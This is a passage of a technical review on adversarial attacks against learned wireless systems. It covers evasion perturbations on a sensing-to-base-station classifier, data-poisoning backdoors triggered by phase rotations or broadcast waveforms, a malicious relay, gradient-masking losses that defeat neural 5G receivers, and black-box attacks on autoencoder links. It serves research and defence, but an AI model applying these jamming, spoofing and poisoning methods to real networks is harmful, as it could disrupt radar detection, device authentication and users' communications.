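The perturbation and the signal now share one channel, so they arrive in perfect alignment with no phase error between them. The sender also knows $x$ in advance. This removes the problems that make an outside attack difficult, so success at concealment is little evidence of what an outsider could do. However, $d$ also reaches the intended receiver and causes errors there. Flowers, Buehrer and Headley (2019), in *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications*, therefore judged this kind of "self-protect" attack by the bit errors it caused as well as by how well it fooled the classifier.

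Wang and Wang (2026), in *Secure Communication via Modulation Order Confusion*, object that small perturbations always reduce the intended receiver's accuracy and do little against classifiers built on hand-designed features. They propose disguising the modulation itself. To make a four-point modulation look like 16-QAM, for example, the sender divides the 16 points into four groups of four, assigns one group to each original symbol, and transmits a randomly chosen point from that symbol's group. The intended receiver knows the groups and can recover the original symbols, while an eavesdropper receives what looks like ordinary 16-QAM. The 16 points lie closer together than the original four, so noise causes more errors. The sender therefore adjusts the probabilities within each group to make the disguise as good as possible for a given error rate.

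The scheme uses no gradients and needs no information about the eavesdropper's classifier. Wang and Wang also describe the opposite disguise, in which the sender uses fewer points and conveys the missing information through how long each one lasts. Their versions for several antennas work with an unmodified receiver. They report that the disguises resisted both neural networks and hand-designed classifiers in simulations.

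## A device that senses the spectrum and a base station that classifies

The classifiers in the previous section worked directly on the signal an antenna received. In a mobile network, a cheap device may instead record the signal and send data about it to a base station some distance away, which classifies the signal. An attacker can then interfere with either the unknown transmitter's signal to the device or the device's transmission to the base station. In *Task-Oriented Communications for NextG*, Sagduyu, Ulukus and Yener (2022) simulated a small system of this kind and attacked it.

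One of the two intended uses is detecting radar in the 3.5 GHz Citizens Broadband Radio Service band in the United States. The band originally belonged to federal users such as tactical radar, and commercial networks now share it. When sensors detect the radar, a cloud service called the Spectrum Access System manages the commercial transmissions to prevent interference. An attacker who hides the radar from the sensors exposes it to interference, and one who fakes a detection could force commercial users off the band when no radar is present.

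The other use is identifying devices by their radio fingerprints before the network admits them. If a device is mislabeled, the network could admit an impostor or lock out a legitimate device.

Both uses come down to naming a signal's type, so Sagduyu and colleagues replaced them with a simpler problem. The device receives a signal in one of two modulations, and the base station has to say which. Binary phase-shift keying (BPSK) uses two opposite points in the complex plane, and quadrature phase-shift keying (QPSK) uses four, a quarter-turn apart. Each example is a window of 64 I/Q samples, or 128 real numbers. Of the 5,000 simulated examples, 4,000 were for training and 1,000 for testing. Each hop adds its own Gaussian noise:

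$$u = s + n_s, \qquad z = E(u), \qquad \hat\ell = D(z + n_c)$$

The device records $u$, which is the signal $s$ plus sensing noise $n_s$. Its encoder $E$ turns the 64 samples into a single complex number $z$, which the device transmits. The base station receives $z$ plus the link's noise $n_c$, and its network $D$ outputs the label $\hat\ell$. Sensing and the link have separate signal-to-noise ratios, SNR$_s$ and SNR$_c$.

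### Three ways to divide the work

In this arrangement, called *task-oriented communication*, the designer trains the system to deliver what the task needs, here a label, instead of the original data. Training treats $E$ and $D$ as one network with simulated noise between them and uses the error at the base station to adjust the weights of both. Sagduyu and colleagues compared this joint design with two simpler ones, in which the device either classifies the signal itself and sends the answer or sends the whole recording for the base station to classify.

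| | Classify, then send | Send, then classify | Train both ends jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent per window | 1 bit | 64 complex numbers | 1 complex number |
| Weights in total | 27,558 | 93,606 | 25,276 |
| Weights in the device | 27,558 | 33,024 | 24,898 |
| Accuracy | Very close to the joint design | Lowest | Close to a classifier with no link |
| What a captured device holds | The classifier and its answers | The recordings | The encoder and its outputs |

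The second design sends 64 numbers but works worse than the joint design, which sends one, because it trains its encoder and decoder to reproduce the entire recording, including the sensing noise, and then passes the result to a separately trained classifier. The joint design only has to preserve the difference between two modulations. Its saving in airtime is typical of the approach. According to *Task-Oriented Visual Feature Compression via Residual Vector Quantization for Device-Edge Multimodal Inference* (2026), discarding what the task doesn't need can shrink a transmission more than tenfold with little effect on accuracy.

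Sagduyu and colleagues reject the first design because a device may lack the computing power to classify, and because someone who captures or hacks it could learn, for example, when the radar is on. Their own numbers weaken both objections. Going by the layer sizes, the device holds 24,898 of the joint design's 25,276 weights, which is 90 per cent as many as it would need to do the whole job. With two classes and one number to send, the encoder is probably doing the classification already, which would also explain why the two designs are about equally accurate. Someone who captured the device could feed it known BPSK and QPSK signals, see where the outputs fall in the complex plane, and interpret later outputs without the 378 weights in the base station. A task with many classes and a larger network at the base station might divide the work more evenly.

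The first design also has a security advantage on the link, because its answer is a bit, which 5G's ordinary encryption and integrity protection can cover. The joint design transmits a learned amplitude and phase. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Secure Communications, Sensing, and Computing Towards Next-Generation Networks* that systems which merge compression with error protection in this way behave much like analogue radio, and that conventional digital encryption is hard to apply to them.

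### Five places to attack

| Place | What the attacker does | What the attacker needs | Tested by Sagduyu and colleagues (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensed signal | Adds a perturbation while the device is recording | A transmitter within range of the device | Yes, evasion |
| Device | Reads, alters or replaces the encoder's output | Physical or remote access | No |
| Link | Perturbs, jams or replaces the transmitted number | A transmitter within range of the base station, and exact timing | No |
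| Base-station model | Supplies a network with a hidden backdoor | A way into the software supply | Only through poisoned training |
| Training set | Adds triggers and changes labels | Write access to the data | Yes, backdoor |

An integrity code would protect the report as it crosses the link but not the signal that the device senses, as in the earlier example of the hidden transmitter. A captured device could also sign false reports.

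The attack on the base-station model comes through software. Open RAN is an effort to let operators combine network software from different suppliers. It includes a RAN intelligent controller (RIC), a platform that steers base stations and runs programs called xApps. Sagduyu and colleagues describe an attacker who trains a classifier with a backdoor and releases it as an xApp. The classifier works normally until a signal with the trigger arrives.

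*Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* (2026) studies an attack inside the device. The network is split between the device and an edge server, and the attacker manipulates the intermediate values before the device sends them. Attacks succeeded substantially more often and produced more confident wrong answers when the split was deeper, meaning after more of the network's layers. The joint design above has a very deep split, since nearly all of its computation comes before the link.

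### Evasion on the sensing hop

For the evasion attack, Sagduyu and colleagues perturbed the signal that the device records. They computed the gradient of the final error backwards through the base station's network, the link and the device's network, and used it in the fast gradient sign method. They expressed the attack's power relative to the sensing noise as a perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR), and averaged the results over SNRs from 0 to 10 dB on both hops.

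| PNR | Accuracy on BPSK, pushed towards QPSK | Accuracy on both types, pushed towards any error |
|---|---|---|
| −5 dB | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| −3 dB | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| −1 dB | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 0 dB | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| −5 dB, Gaussian noise instead | 0.88 | 0.91 |

Averaged over the four power levels, accuracy under the attack was 85 per cent lower than under Gaussian noise for BPSK and 76 per cent lower for both types. These must be relative reductions, and they imply an average accuracy under noise of about 0.80 for BPSK and 0.85 for both types. Noise can at worst reduce a balanced two-way choice to guessing, an accuracy of 0.5. The directed signal lowers accuracy well below that, so the system is wrong most of the time.

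Subtracting the SNR from the PNR gives the PSR. At a PNR of −5 dB, the attacker's power was about a third of the legitimate signal's in the noisiest tests and a thirtieth in the cleanest. The averages don't show how much of the damage came from the noisy cases, where the perturbation was not small.

The attacker in this test knows both networks and the recorded signal, and the perturbation arrives perfectly aligned. An outsider would struggle to meet all these conditions, as the previous section explained. But the test may understate the threat in one respect, because the sign method it uses needs about 2 dB more power than a signal proportional to the gradient when the target is a linear classifier with randomly drawn weights.

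### Is the second hop harder to attack?

Sagduyu and colleagues note that the same attack is possible on the link to the base station but didn't test it. The linear model from the previous section at least gives a prediction, because a directed signal's advantage over noise depends on the number of dimensions:

$$10 \log_{10} 128 \approx 21 \text{ dB}, \qquad 10 \log_{10} 2 \approx 3 \text{ dB}$$

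The device's input has 128 real dimensions and the base station's has two. On the link, an attacker who knows the best direction should therefore need only about 3 dB less power than one who sends noise. An attacker who doesn't know the phase should need as much power as one who sends noise, because a signal with a random phase in two dimensions points in a random direction, just as noise does. On the sensing hop, the same attacker would still have an 18 dB advantage over noise.

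This doesn't make the link safe. Suppose the encoder sends +1 for one modulation and −1 for the other, and the base station decides by the sign. To flip the answer, the attacker must add a little more than 1 in the right direction, which takes about the same power as the legitimate signal but only for one sample. The sensing attack at a PNR of −5 dB uses less power but lasts for 64 samples, so its total energy is between 2 and 20 times that of one legitimate sample. If both signals arrive equally strong, the link attacker needs a more powerful transmitter and much better timing, but less energy. The link attacker also doesn't need a gradient, because pushing +1 past zero is ordinary interference.

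The published results are consistent with this prediction but don't test it properly. On the sensing hop, the directed signal at −5 dB did more damage than noise could at any power. The gap there is clearly large, but it can't be measured at equal accuracy because noise never lowers accuracy that far. The nearest test for a link is in a companion paper, *Is Semantic Communications Secure?* (2022), which simulates a transmitter sending pictures of handwritten digits in 40 channel uses at an SNR of 5 dB. A directed perturbation of the received signal was very effective even at a low PNR, while Gaussian noise had to be much stronger than the receiver's own noise to be effective. Those 40 channel uses carry 40 or 80 real numbers, depending on whether each use carries one or two, and the linear model predicts a gap of 16 to 19 dB for that many. The test therefore doesn't cover the 3 dB prediction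 for a one-number link, which is still only a calculation.

The companion paper also combined two attacks, slightly changing the picture before transmission and perturbing the radio signal, which did more damage together than either did alone. When only the picture was attacked, a change of strength 0.3 cut digit recognition accuracy to 0.11, close to guessing among ten digits. The mean-square error of the rebuilt picture rose from 0.019 without an attack to 0.09. The paper calls this error small, but a uniformly dark grey picture would have an error of about 0.095 on these digits, so at this strength the attack also does considerable visible damage.

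### A backdoor set off by a phase shift

In the backdoor attack, Sagduyu and colleagues took some of the BPSK training examples, rotated them by 36° and relabelled them as QPSK. They then trained the device's and the base station's networks on the mixture. Once the networks are in use, an attacker sends BPSK with the same rotation, and it is classified as QPSK.

With a poisoning ratio of 0.1, the system correctly identified only 11 per cent of the rotated BPSK signals, compared with 89 per cent of ordinary BPSK and 93 per cent of QPSK. Raising the ratio to 0.4 lowered accuracy on rotated BPSK to 4 per cent, but it also lowered accuracy on ordinary BPSK to 80 per cent, which would make the tampering easier to notice. The attack worked better at higher SNRs, because noise also obscures the trigger.

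Someone who controls the transmitter can easily use the trigger, for example to disguise an unauthorized device as something else. It is harder for an outsider to make another radio's signal trigger the backdoor. Turning a point by 36° means moving it by $2 \sin 18° \approx 0.62$ of its amplitude, so the outsider would have to transmit at a PSR of −4 dB and know every symbol in advance.

A real channel would also rotate the signal. When a channel only adds Gaussian noise, BPSK always arrives at the same angle, so a 36° rotation stands out. With an unknown channel phase, ordinary BPSK can arrive at any angle. Because BPSK looks the same after a 180° rotation, a fifth of clean signals would land within 18° of the trigger's angle by chance. The attacker would need a receiver that corrects the channel's rotation but not the trigger's.

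### What two classes and Gaussian noise leave out

BPSK and QPSK are much easier to tell apart than radar and background signals, or two phones of the same model. A short formula can separate them, because squaring BPSK samples gives the same value every time, while squaring QPSK samples gives two opposite values that average to nearly zero. The simulation is therefore weak evidence of how accurate the three designs would be on a task that needs a neural network, or of how much power an attacker would need to fool them there. The networks also have about six times as many weights as training examples. Networks trained on so little data may have more irregular decision boundaries, and be easier to fool, than ones trained on a large collection of recordings.

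When a classifier has only two labels, any error produces the other label, so causing an error is the same as forcing a chosen wrong label. In the fingerprinting experiments by Ma and colleagues, which had ten devices, forcing a chosen label took considerably more power than causing any error. An attacker impersonating a particular phone among thousands would have to force a chosen label.

Most studies of this kind of split inference assume either Gaussian noise or flat fading, in which the channel changes all frequencies equally, and neglect the uneven fading of real channels (*Task-Oriented Communication with Hybrid-Precision Models*, 2026). Studies of attacks also tend to omit the attacker's channel. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Disruption*, list 17 earlier attacks on learned radio links, and only four of them model the path from the attacker to the receiver.

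### A relay that cheats

Most later papers use pictures instead of recorded radio signals and call the subject *semantic communication*, which is transmission that aims to preserve meaning. In these experiments the meaning is usually a class label, and the receiver often also rebuilds the picture. *AI-Native Task-Oriented Semantic Communications over a Relay* (Sagduyu, Erpek and Yener, 2026) avoids the attacker's alignment problem by putting the attacker inside the network.

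Their transmitter turns a small colour photograph, in one of ten classes, into 16 complex numbers. The destination receives one copy directly and another through a relay halfway along the path. In the simulation, received power falls with the fourth power of distance, so each of the relay's hops is 12 dB stronger than the direct path. Relaying raised the accuracy of classification by up to 42 percentage points. A malicious relay sends

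$$\tilde x = \mathcal{N}\big(f(y) + \alpha\, \delta(y)\big)$$

where $y$ is what it received, $f$ its normal processing and $\delta$ a small neural network with about 51,000 weights. The scaling $\mathcal{N}$ keeps the total power at its normal level, so a simple power meter would detect nothing. The attacker trains $\delta$ offline, with full knowledge of the destination's classifier, to make the classifier's output as uncertain as possible and as different as possible from its normal output. In use, $\delta$ runs once for each signal and needs neither the correct label nor a new gradient.

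The attack sharply reduced accuracy across the range of SNRs, even though the direct copy reached the destination unaltered. The destination had trained with an honest relay and probably relied on the stronger copy. The perturbation leaves the same antenna as the relayed signal, so both pass through the same channel and stay aligned. The experiment sets $\alpha$ to 0.2, but $\delta$ has its own adjustable gain, so the perturbation's amplitude wasn't necessarily a fifth of the signal's. Because the attacker is a trusted node, the result is little evidence of what an outsider with a transmitter could do.

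### Are learned links weaker than ordinary ones?

*Unanticipated Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Communication* (Zhang, Shao and colleagues, 2026) found that a learned link was harder to attack than a conventional one, although many papers assume the opposite because neural networks are easy to fool. Both links had the same power, bandwidth and channel. The conventional link compressed a picture and protected it with a low-density parity-check (LDPC) code, the type of error-correcting code that 5G uses for data. The attacker knew everything about either system and tried to damage the picture to a fixed level with as little power as possible. At an SNR of 12 dB, this took about 14 times as much power against the learned link as against the conventional one. In a second test, on channel reports, the ratio was about 16.

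Their explanation is that training with noise makes the decoder smooth. Suppose that a change of length $\|s\|$ in the received signal never moves the decoder's output by more than $G\|s\|$. If the squared error without an attack is $D_0$, an attack with energy $\rho$ can raise its square root to at most $\sqrt{D_0} + G\sqrt{\rho}$. Reaching an error $D_1$ therefore takes at least

$$\rho \ge \frac{(\sqrt{D_1} - \sqrt{D_0})^2}{G^2}$$

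A smoother decoder has a smaller $G$, so the attacker needs more power. An LDPC decoder is not smooth, because it corrects all errors up to some level of interference and then fails abruptly.

The size of the advantage depends on how good the attacks are. Zhang and colleagues designed a new attack on the weak points of LDPC codes, and their other attack on the same code would have given a factor of 5 instead of 14. A better attack on the learned link could reduce the factor further. The study also measured damage to the picture, but a much smaller change can alter a classifier's answer. When an LDPC decoder fails in 5G, a checksum normally reveals the failure and the receiver can ask for the data again, whereas a learned decoder outputs a worse picture or a wrong label without signalling a failure.

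Fallahreyhani, Azmi and colleagues (2026), in *TwinViT-DeepJSCC*, caution that a link that tolerates random channel noise may not tolerate an optimized perturbation. Training with noise can make a learned link more robust than a conventional code and still leave it far more sensitive to such a perturbation than to noise.

### Triggers sent over the air

The 2022 phase trigger depended on a channel that didn't rotate the signal. The backdoor in *Wireless Backdoor Attack and Defense for Semantic Communications over Multiple Access Channel* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, 2026) doesn't need that condition. Two transmitters send pictures to one receiver at the same time, each using 100 complex numbers, and the attacker adds a fixed, random-looking waveform to the shared signal as the trigger. During training, the trigger passes through its own randomly fading channel, so the receiver learns to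 respond to it at different strengths and phases, an advantage that an evasion attacker doesn't have.

The attack made the receiver assign a chosen label to the second transmitter's pictures, while the first transmitter's pictures received that label at about the rate of chance. Without the trigger, the receiver's accuracy fell by only 0.07 per cent on average. If the trigger arrived at a different offset from the one used in training, the attack's success dropped nearly to chance. Randomizing the offset during training largely solved this problem. At a trigger power 10 dB below the signal's and a poisoning rate of 0.1, the attack kept 95 per cent of its success with 5 possible offsets and 92 per cent with 10.

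An attacker who transmits the waveform during training also needs access to the labels or to the training program. The simulation replaces the correct label with the attacker's choice whenever the trigger is present, which a radio transmitter can't do.

The same paper tests a defence that adds other random waveforms during training and keeps the correct labels. The defence reduced the attack's success to about the level of guessing. The defender didn't need the attacker's exact waveform, but it drew its own waveforms in the same way as the attacker, so the test doesn't cover other kinds of trigger.

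An attacker may not need to transmit a trigger. *A Channel-Triggered Backdoor Attack on Wireless Semantic Image Reconstruction* (2025) uses properties of the radio channel as the trigger, whereas earlier attacks put a visible pattern in the picture. *Toward Polymorphic Backdoor against Semantic Communication via Intensity-Based Poisoning* (2026) describes an attack on links for self-driving cars in which the trigger is an element of the scene, and the receiver's reconstruction leaves that element out. The same paper notes that earlier backdoors each had one trigger and one fixed effect, and proposes a backdoor with several possible targets.

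Defenders can look for inputs that produce unusual values inside the model. *Model Forensics in AI-Native Wireless Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for semantic communication that records the typical values for clean samples and flags any sample too far from them. In the reported tests, one version caught every poisoned sample and was 96.5 to 97 per cent accurate overall, so all its errors were clean samples flagged by mistake, at least 3 per cent of all samples. If one transmission in a thousand carried a trigger, an operator could expect 30 or more false alarms for every poisoned transmission it caught.

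## Attacks on neural receivers and learned transmission codes

Most of a phone's traffic is useful only if the base station recovers the exact bits, and a neural network can do some or all of that recovery. A *neural receiver* processes signals that the transmitter builds in the standard way. An *end-to-end autoencoder* also replaces the standard transmission code with one that the transmitter and receiver learn together.

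### What a neural receiver replaces

A conventional receiver works in three steps. It estimates the channel from the pilots, undoes the channel's effect on the data (equalization), and converts each corrected complex number into a confidence for each bit it carries (demapping). The confidence is a log-likelihood ratio (LLR):

$$\ell = \ln \frac{P(b = 0 \mid y)}{P(b = 1 \mid y)}$$

The sign of a log-likelihood ratio (LLR) gives the bit's more likely value, and its size gives the confidence. An LLR of 2 means odds of about 7 to 1, and an LLR of 10 means odds of about 22,000 to 1. The LDPC decoder then uses the redundant bits to correct the errors.

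A neural receiver does all three steps at once. The best-known design, DeepRx, is a convolutional network that maps the received grid straight to LLRs, as *When Does a Neural Receiver Help?* (2026) describes. The LDPC decoder is unchanged.

An over-the-air test shows why an operator might want a neural receiver. In *Design and Over-the-Air Evaluation of a Digital Twin-Driven Site-Specific Neural Receiver*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026) scanned a corridor with radar, built a 3D model of it and used the model to simulate 28,671 radio channels. They trained a network of about 435,000 weights on these channels. For each cell of the grid, the network takes as input the received sample, a rough channel estimate and the distance to the nearest pilots. The team then sent 5G signals between two software-defined radios in the real corridor and measured the uplink rate at five positions, three of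 which are shown here.

| Position | Neural, trained on the corridor | Conventional | Neural, trained on 3GPP's standard channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line of sight | 23.9 Mb/s | 15.5 Mb/s | 9.5 Mb/s |
| Corner without line of sight | 16.2 Mb/s | 4.1 Mb/s | 2.4 Mb/s |
| Weakest position | 3.7 Mb/s | 3.4 Mb/s | 0 Mb/s |

At these positions the neural receiver with generic training did worse than the conventional one, so the gain depends on training for the site. Site-specific training may also make attacks harder. MathWorks publishes a trained DeepRx with 1.23 million weights, according to *When Does a Neural Receiver Help?*. An attacker could use it as a surrogate model, but whether a perturbation computed on it would fool a receiver trained for one corridor is an open question.

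### An attack that did no better than noise

*On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders* (Saini, Mohammadi and Gerstacker, 2026) describes attacks on two neural receivers in a simulated 5G uplink. One receiver, from the open-source link simulator Sionna, had 4.86 million weights, and the other, a reduced DeepRx, had 0.64 million. Each block carried 1,392 information bits, which the LDPC code expanded to 2,784. The attacker could alter 3,584 complex numbers, one for each combination of 2 receive antennas, 14 OFDM symbols and 128 subcarriers.

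The first attacks were the usual gradient attacks, in one-step and 100-step versions. The attacker knew the weights and the channel, measured the loss on the decoded bits, and backpropagated it through the decoder and the receiver. Both versions did about as much damage as Gaussian noise of equal power. At a PSR of −8 dB or less, they had no visible effect on the block error rate (BLER), the share of data blocks that the receiver fails to decode.

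It is hard to believe that a directed signal has no advantage over noise here. The input has 7,168 real dimensions, for which the linear model predicts an advantage of about 39 dB. That figure is only a guide, because a block error is not a single linear score.

### How the gradient disappears

An LDPC code consists of many parity checks, each of which requires a small group of bits to contain an even number of ones. The decoder works by *belief propagation*. In each round, every check calculates what the other bits in its group imply about each bit. If there are two other bits, with LLRs $\ell_a$ and $\ell_b$, the implied LLR is

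$$\ell_{\text{out}} = 2 \tanh^{-1}\!\big(\tanh(\ell_a/2)\,\tanh(\ell_b/2)\big)$$

The decoder adds the results from all of a bit's checks to the bit's original LLR and begins the next round.

The function $\tanh(\ell/2)$ is nearly flat when $\ell$ is large. It is 0.76 at an LLR of 2 and 0.9999 at 10, and can never exceed 1. If $\ell_a$ is 10 and $\ell_b$ is 2, a small change in $\ell_a$ changes the output by only about 0.0003 times as much. Saini and colleagues trace the attack's failure to this flatness:

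1. On a good link, the receiver outputs large LLRs, which lie on the flat part of the curve.
2. The output of a check hardly depends on them, so its slope with respect to them is close to zero.
3. Each round makes the LLRs of correct bits larger, which makes the next round flatter still.
4. The chain rule multiplies the slopes of all ten rounds together.

To check this, they measured the loss after each round. On the Sionna receiver, the gradient's length was about $10^{-3}$ after the first round and $10^{-7}$ after the fifth. On DeepRx it fell to about $10^{-9}$ after the fourth. A small gradient needn't be a problem in itself, because the attack rescales every gradient to a fixed length. But gradients this small are at the limit of numerical precision, so their direction is presumably mostly rounding error and the resulting perturbation mostly random noise.

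The flat curve may be only part of the explanation, because the inverse tanh in the formula partly undoes the flattening. When $\ell_a$ and $\ell_b$ are large and equal, a small change in either one still changes the output by about half as much, at least in exact arithmetic. The loss also flattens. Saini and colleagues used cross-entropy, whose slope for a correct bit with a confidence of $\ell$ is about $e^{-\ell}$, so a rise of nine in the LLRs would by itself shrink the gradient by a factor of about 8,000. Their measurements don't separate the two effects, because every loss they computed after the decoder was a cross-entropy. Using a loss that doesn't flatten at the decoder's output would separate them.

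### Two losses that restore the attack

Their first replacement adds up the cross-entropy after every round instead of using only the last:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BP}} = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \mathcal{L}^{(i)}$$

The early rounds have usable gradients and dominate the sum. Other researchers had introduced this sum to train neural decoders, whose gradients vanish in the same way.

The second replacement, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LLR}}$, leaves out the decoder and attacks the LLRs that go into it. Each coded bit $j$ gets a score, and the loss is the average score:

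$$\text{score}_j = \max(0,\; m - s_j \ell_j)$$

Here $\ell_j$ is the bit's LLR and $s_j$ is its correct sign, +1 or −1. With the margin $m$ set to 2, a bit counts only if its LLR has the wrong sign, or has the correct sign but a magnitude below 2. The attack therefore works on the weakest bits first. Its gradient was about $10^{-3}$ on both receivers, ten thousand times the original gradient on one and a million times on the other.

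When Saini and colleagues computed a perturbation for one particular channel, noise sample and block, and used it on exactly those, both losses produced a BLER of nearly 1 at every power tested, down to −12 dB. In a harder test they applied the perturbations unchanged to channels that the attacker had not seen:

| Receiver | Loss | BLER at −12 dB | BLER at −4 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sionna | $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BP}}$ | 0.00014 | 0.77 |
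| Sionna | $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LLR}}$ | 0.23 | 0.76 |
| DeepRx | $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BP}}$ | 0.000014 | 0.54 |
| DeepRx | $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LLR}}$ | 0.03 | 0.72 |

They report that the new losses raised the BLER by one to four orders of magnitude compared with the original attack. The largest gap was on DeepRx at −8 dB, where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LLR}}$ gave a BLER of 0.29, about 10,000 times that of noise of equal power. To block half the data on the Sionna receiver, the attacker needed a PSR of −10 dB with $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LLR}}$, −5 dB with $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BP}}$ and −1.5 dB with noise.

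The perturbations from $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LLR}}$ concentrated their power on the OFDM symbols that carry pilots, although the attacker had not been told which symbols these were. Pilot positions do not change with the channel, which would explain why this attack transferred much better to new channels.

Researchers call this failure *gradient masking*. The receivers were fragile, but the usual method couldn't find the direction in which to perturb the signal. Someone who had run only the first two attacks could have published a BLER curve and wrongly called the receivers robust. A failed attack is weak evidence of robustness unless there is a reason why better attacks should fail too. The warning signs here were that 100 steps did no better than one and that a directed signal did no better than noise. The same caution applies to the comparison of learned and LDPC-coded links in the previous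 section.

The results don't show that the attack would work over the air. Saini and colleagues inject the perturbation directly at the receiver's antennas, with perfect timing and frequency, whereas a real attacker's signal would pass through its own channel first. They describe the result as a vulnerability of the model "rather than a realizable over-the-air attack". The simulation also lets the attacker choose a different signal for each receive antenna, but a transmitter with one antenna sends the same waveform to both. The attacker has the receiver's weights even in the harder test, which changes only the channels.

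The study compares the directed perturbations with noise, but it does not compare their effects on neural and conventional receivers. Conventional receivers also depend on pilots, so some of the damage could come from attacking the pilots and have little to do with neural networks.

### Codes that both ends learn

An end-to-end autoencoder also replaces the standard modulation and error-correcting code. A neural encoder turns each of $2^k$ possible messages into $n$ complex numbers, and a neural decoder picks the most likely message given the received signal. Engineers train the two jointly, as in task-oriented communication. The usual research example has $k = 4$ and $n = 7$, so each of 16 messages is sent as 14 real numbers. Such systems are further from practical use than neural receivers, which need no change at the transmitter.

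*Physical Adversarial Attacks Against End-to-End Autoencoder Communication Systems* (Sadeghi and Larsson, 2019) presented the early attack that later papers still use as a benchmark. The attacker doesn't know which message is being sent, so the attack uses a universal perturbation, a single signal designed to cause decoding errors whatever the message. To build it, a program picks a random message, adds noise and the current perturbation, and runs the decoder. If the decoder still recovers the message, the program finds a small extra signal that makes it fail, adds this to the perturbation, and scales the total back to the power limit. Ten rounds were enough to build the perturbation.

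They then attacked a convolutional autoencoder without knowing its weights, using perturbations computed on a fully connected one. To handle unknown timing, they generated many perturbations, kept those that still worked after a random shift, and took the main direction these had in common. The resulting signal did more damage than noise of equal power.

The baseline was a classical Hamming code, which encodes four bits as seven, sent with BPSK. Without an attack, it had about the same BLER as the autoencoder. At a PSR of −6 dB, the autoencoder did worse than the Hamming code under noise and worse still under the attack. The attack harmed the Hamming code no more than noise did.

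### Better searches and more surrogates

*Evolutionary-based Transfer Learning for Physical Attack on End-to-End Autoencoder Communications* (Ho, Lang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the gradient with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm starts with 100 candidate perturbations, some random and some from a gradient method. It scores each by sending every message once and counting the errors, then combines and mutates the best ones for 250 generations. Because this search can work from error counts alone, it still works when gradients vanish. It is practical for perturbations of 14 real numbers but would be much harder for the 7,168 in the neural-receiver test.

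In the white-box version of the attack, the attacker knows the decoder and is perfectly synchronized. With four-bit messages and a perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) of −2 dB, the attack caused a block error rate (BLER) of about 0.2, compared with 0.009 for noise. With three-bit messages sent as five complex numbers and a PSR of −6 dB, the BLER was about 0.001, compared with 0.00001 for noise.

The scores during the search greatly overestimated how well the perturbations worked. In one test, the winning perturbation appeared to cause errors 68 per cent of the time, but only 24 per cent on fresh noise. The algorithm had selected candidates partly because the noise used to score them happened to help cause errors. Averaging over ten noise samples per message made the scores more accurate but did not improve the attack.

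In the black-box version, the attacker knows only the message size, the number of channel uses and the type of channel, and can't query the target. The attacker trains several surrogate autoencoders, finds a perturbation for each, and combines the perturbations into one common direction. A second algorithm searches on all the surrogates at once and shares candidate perturbations between them. The table gives the block error rate (BLER) on a low-noise link, where the signal's energy per bit is 14 dB above the noise density.

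| Surrogates | 2019 method | Separate genetic searches | Joint genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.00007 | 0.00006 |
| 4 | 0.0004 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| 10 | 0.0077 | 0.0086 | 0.0140 |
| 14 | 0.0077 | 0.0087 | 0.0140 |

The number of surrogates mattered far more than the search method. Increasing it from four to ten made every method at least 17 times as effective, while the joint search was always less than twice as effective as the 2019 method. On a noisier link, at 4 dB, the three methods performed almost equally with 14 surrogates, with BLERs between 0.1242 and 0.1245.

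Separately trained autoencoders need not share a weak direction, because under plain Gaussian noise an encoder could rotate its whole set of signals in 14-dimensional space and work just as well. Adding surrogates helps the attack, which suggests that training tends to produce similar orientations, perhaps because the networks and training programs are similar. A target from a different manufacturer might have less in common with the surrogates.

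In another test, Ho and colleagues computed a perturbation on one autoencoder and used it against four other designs at a PSR of −6 dB. The BLER rose from about 0.025 with no attack to between 0.074 and 0.087. This comparison may make the attack look more effective than it is, because a rough calculation for the Hamming code suggests that noise of the same power would raise a BLER of 0.025 to about 0.07.

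Ho and colleagues also simulated fading, errors in the channel estimate, and offsets in timing and frequency. The black-box attacks still caused extra errors under all these conditions, though fewer when the attacker's signal lost more power on the way. They did not test the attacks on radio hardware or try any defences.

Jiang and colleagues assume a much better-informed attacker. In their attack, four attackers with 16 antennas each target four receivers served by one 16-antenna transmitter. One neural network uses the receivers' positions to set the attackers' power, so that the attackers interfere less with each other's targets. A second network, the generator, produces a perturbation from random numbers and the attacker's channel. It is trained against another network, which is trained to distinguish attacked signals from clean ones.

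All parties in the simulation are synchronized, and the attackers have estimates of their channels to the receivers. These channels change independently with every symbol, so in practice an attacker would have to measure each channel value and respond within the same symbol.

Jiang and colleagues report that their method had the highest and steadiest success rate of the six they compared, but they show the rates only in charts and give no block error rate for an unattacked link. They count an attack as successful whenever a message sent within the power limit is decoded wrongly, even if noise alone would have caused the error. The paper's title calls the attacks undetectable, meaning that the attacked waveform stays close to the clean one. They did not test the attacks against a detector, and a real receiver has no clean copy of the waveform for comparison.

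### Does retraining or ordinary coding help?

One remedy is to train the decoder on attacked signals. Dong, Wang and Yao (2021), in *A Robust Adversarial Network-Based End-to-End Communications System With Strong Generalization Ability*, found that this greatly reduced errors under attack but made the autoencoder perform considerably worse on clean signals. They then trained the decoder against a generator that kept producing new perturbations, and gave equal weight to clean and attacked signals. This protected the system about as well without that loss of performance.

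Sadeghi and Larsson had already identified the problem with such results, which is that an attacker can compute a new perturbation for the retrained decoder. Dong and colleagues write that they generated the perturbations from "the MLP decoder", so it is unclear whether they recomputed them after retraining. They also report outperforming the Hamming code, but they decoded it by first rounding every received value to 0 or 1, which discards information about how certain each bit is. When Sadeghi and Larsson used the optimal decoder, the Hamming code performed as well as an autoencoder.

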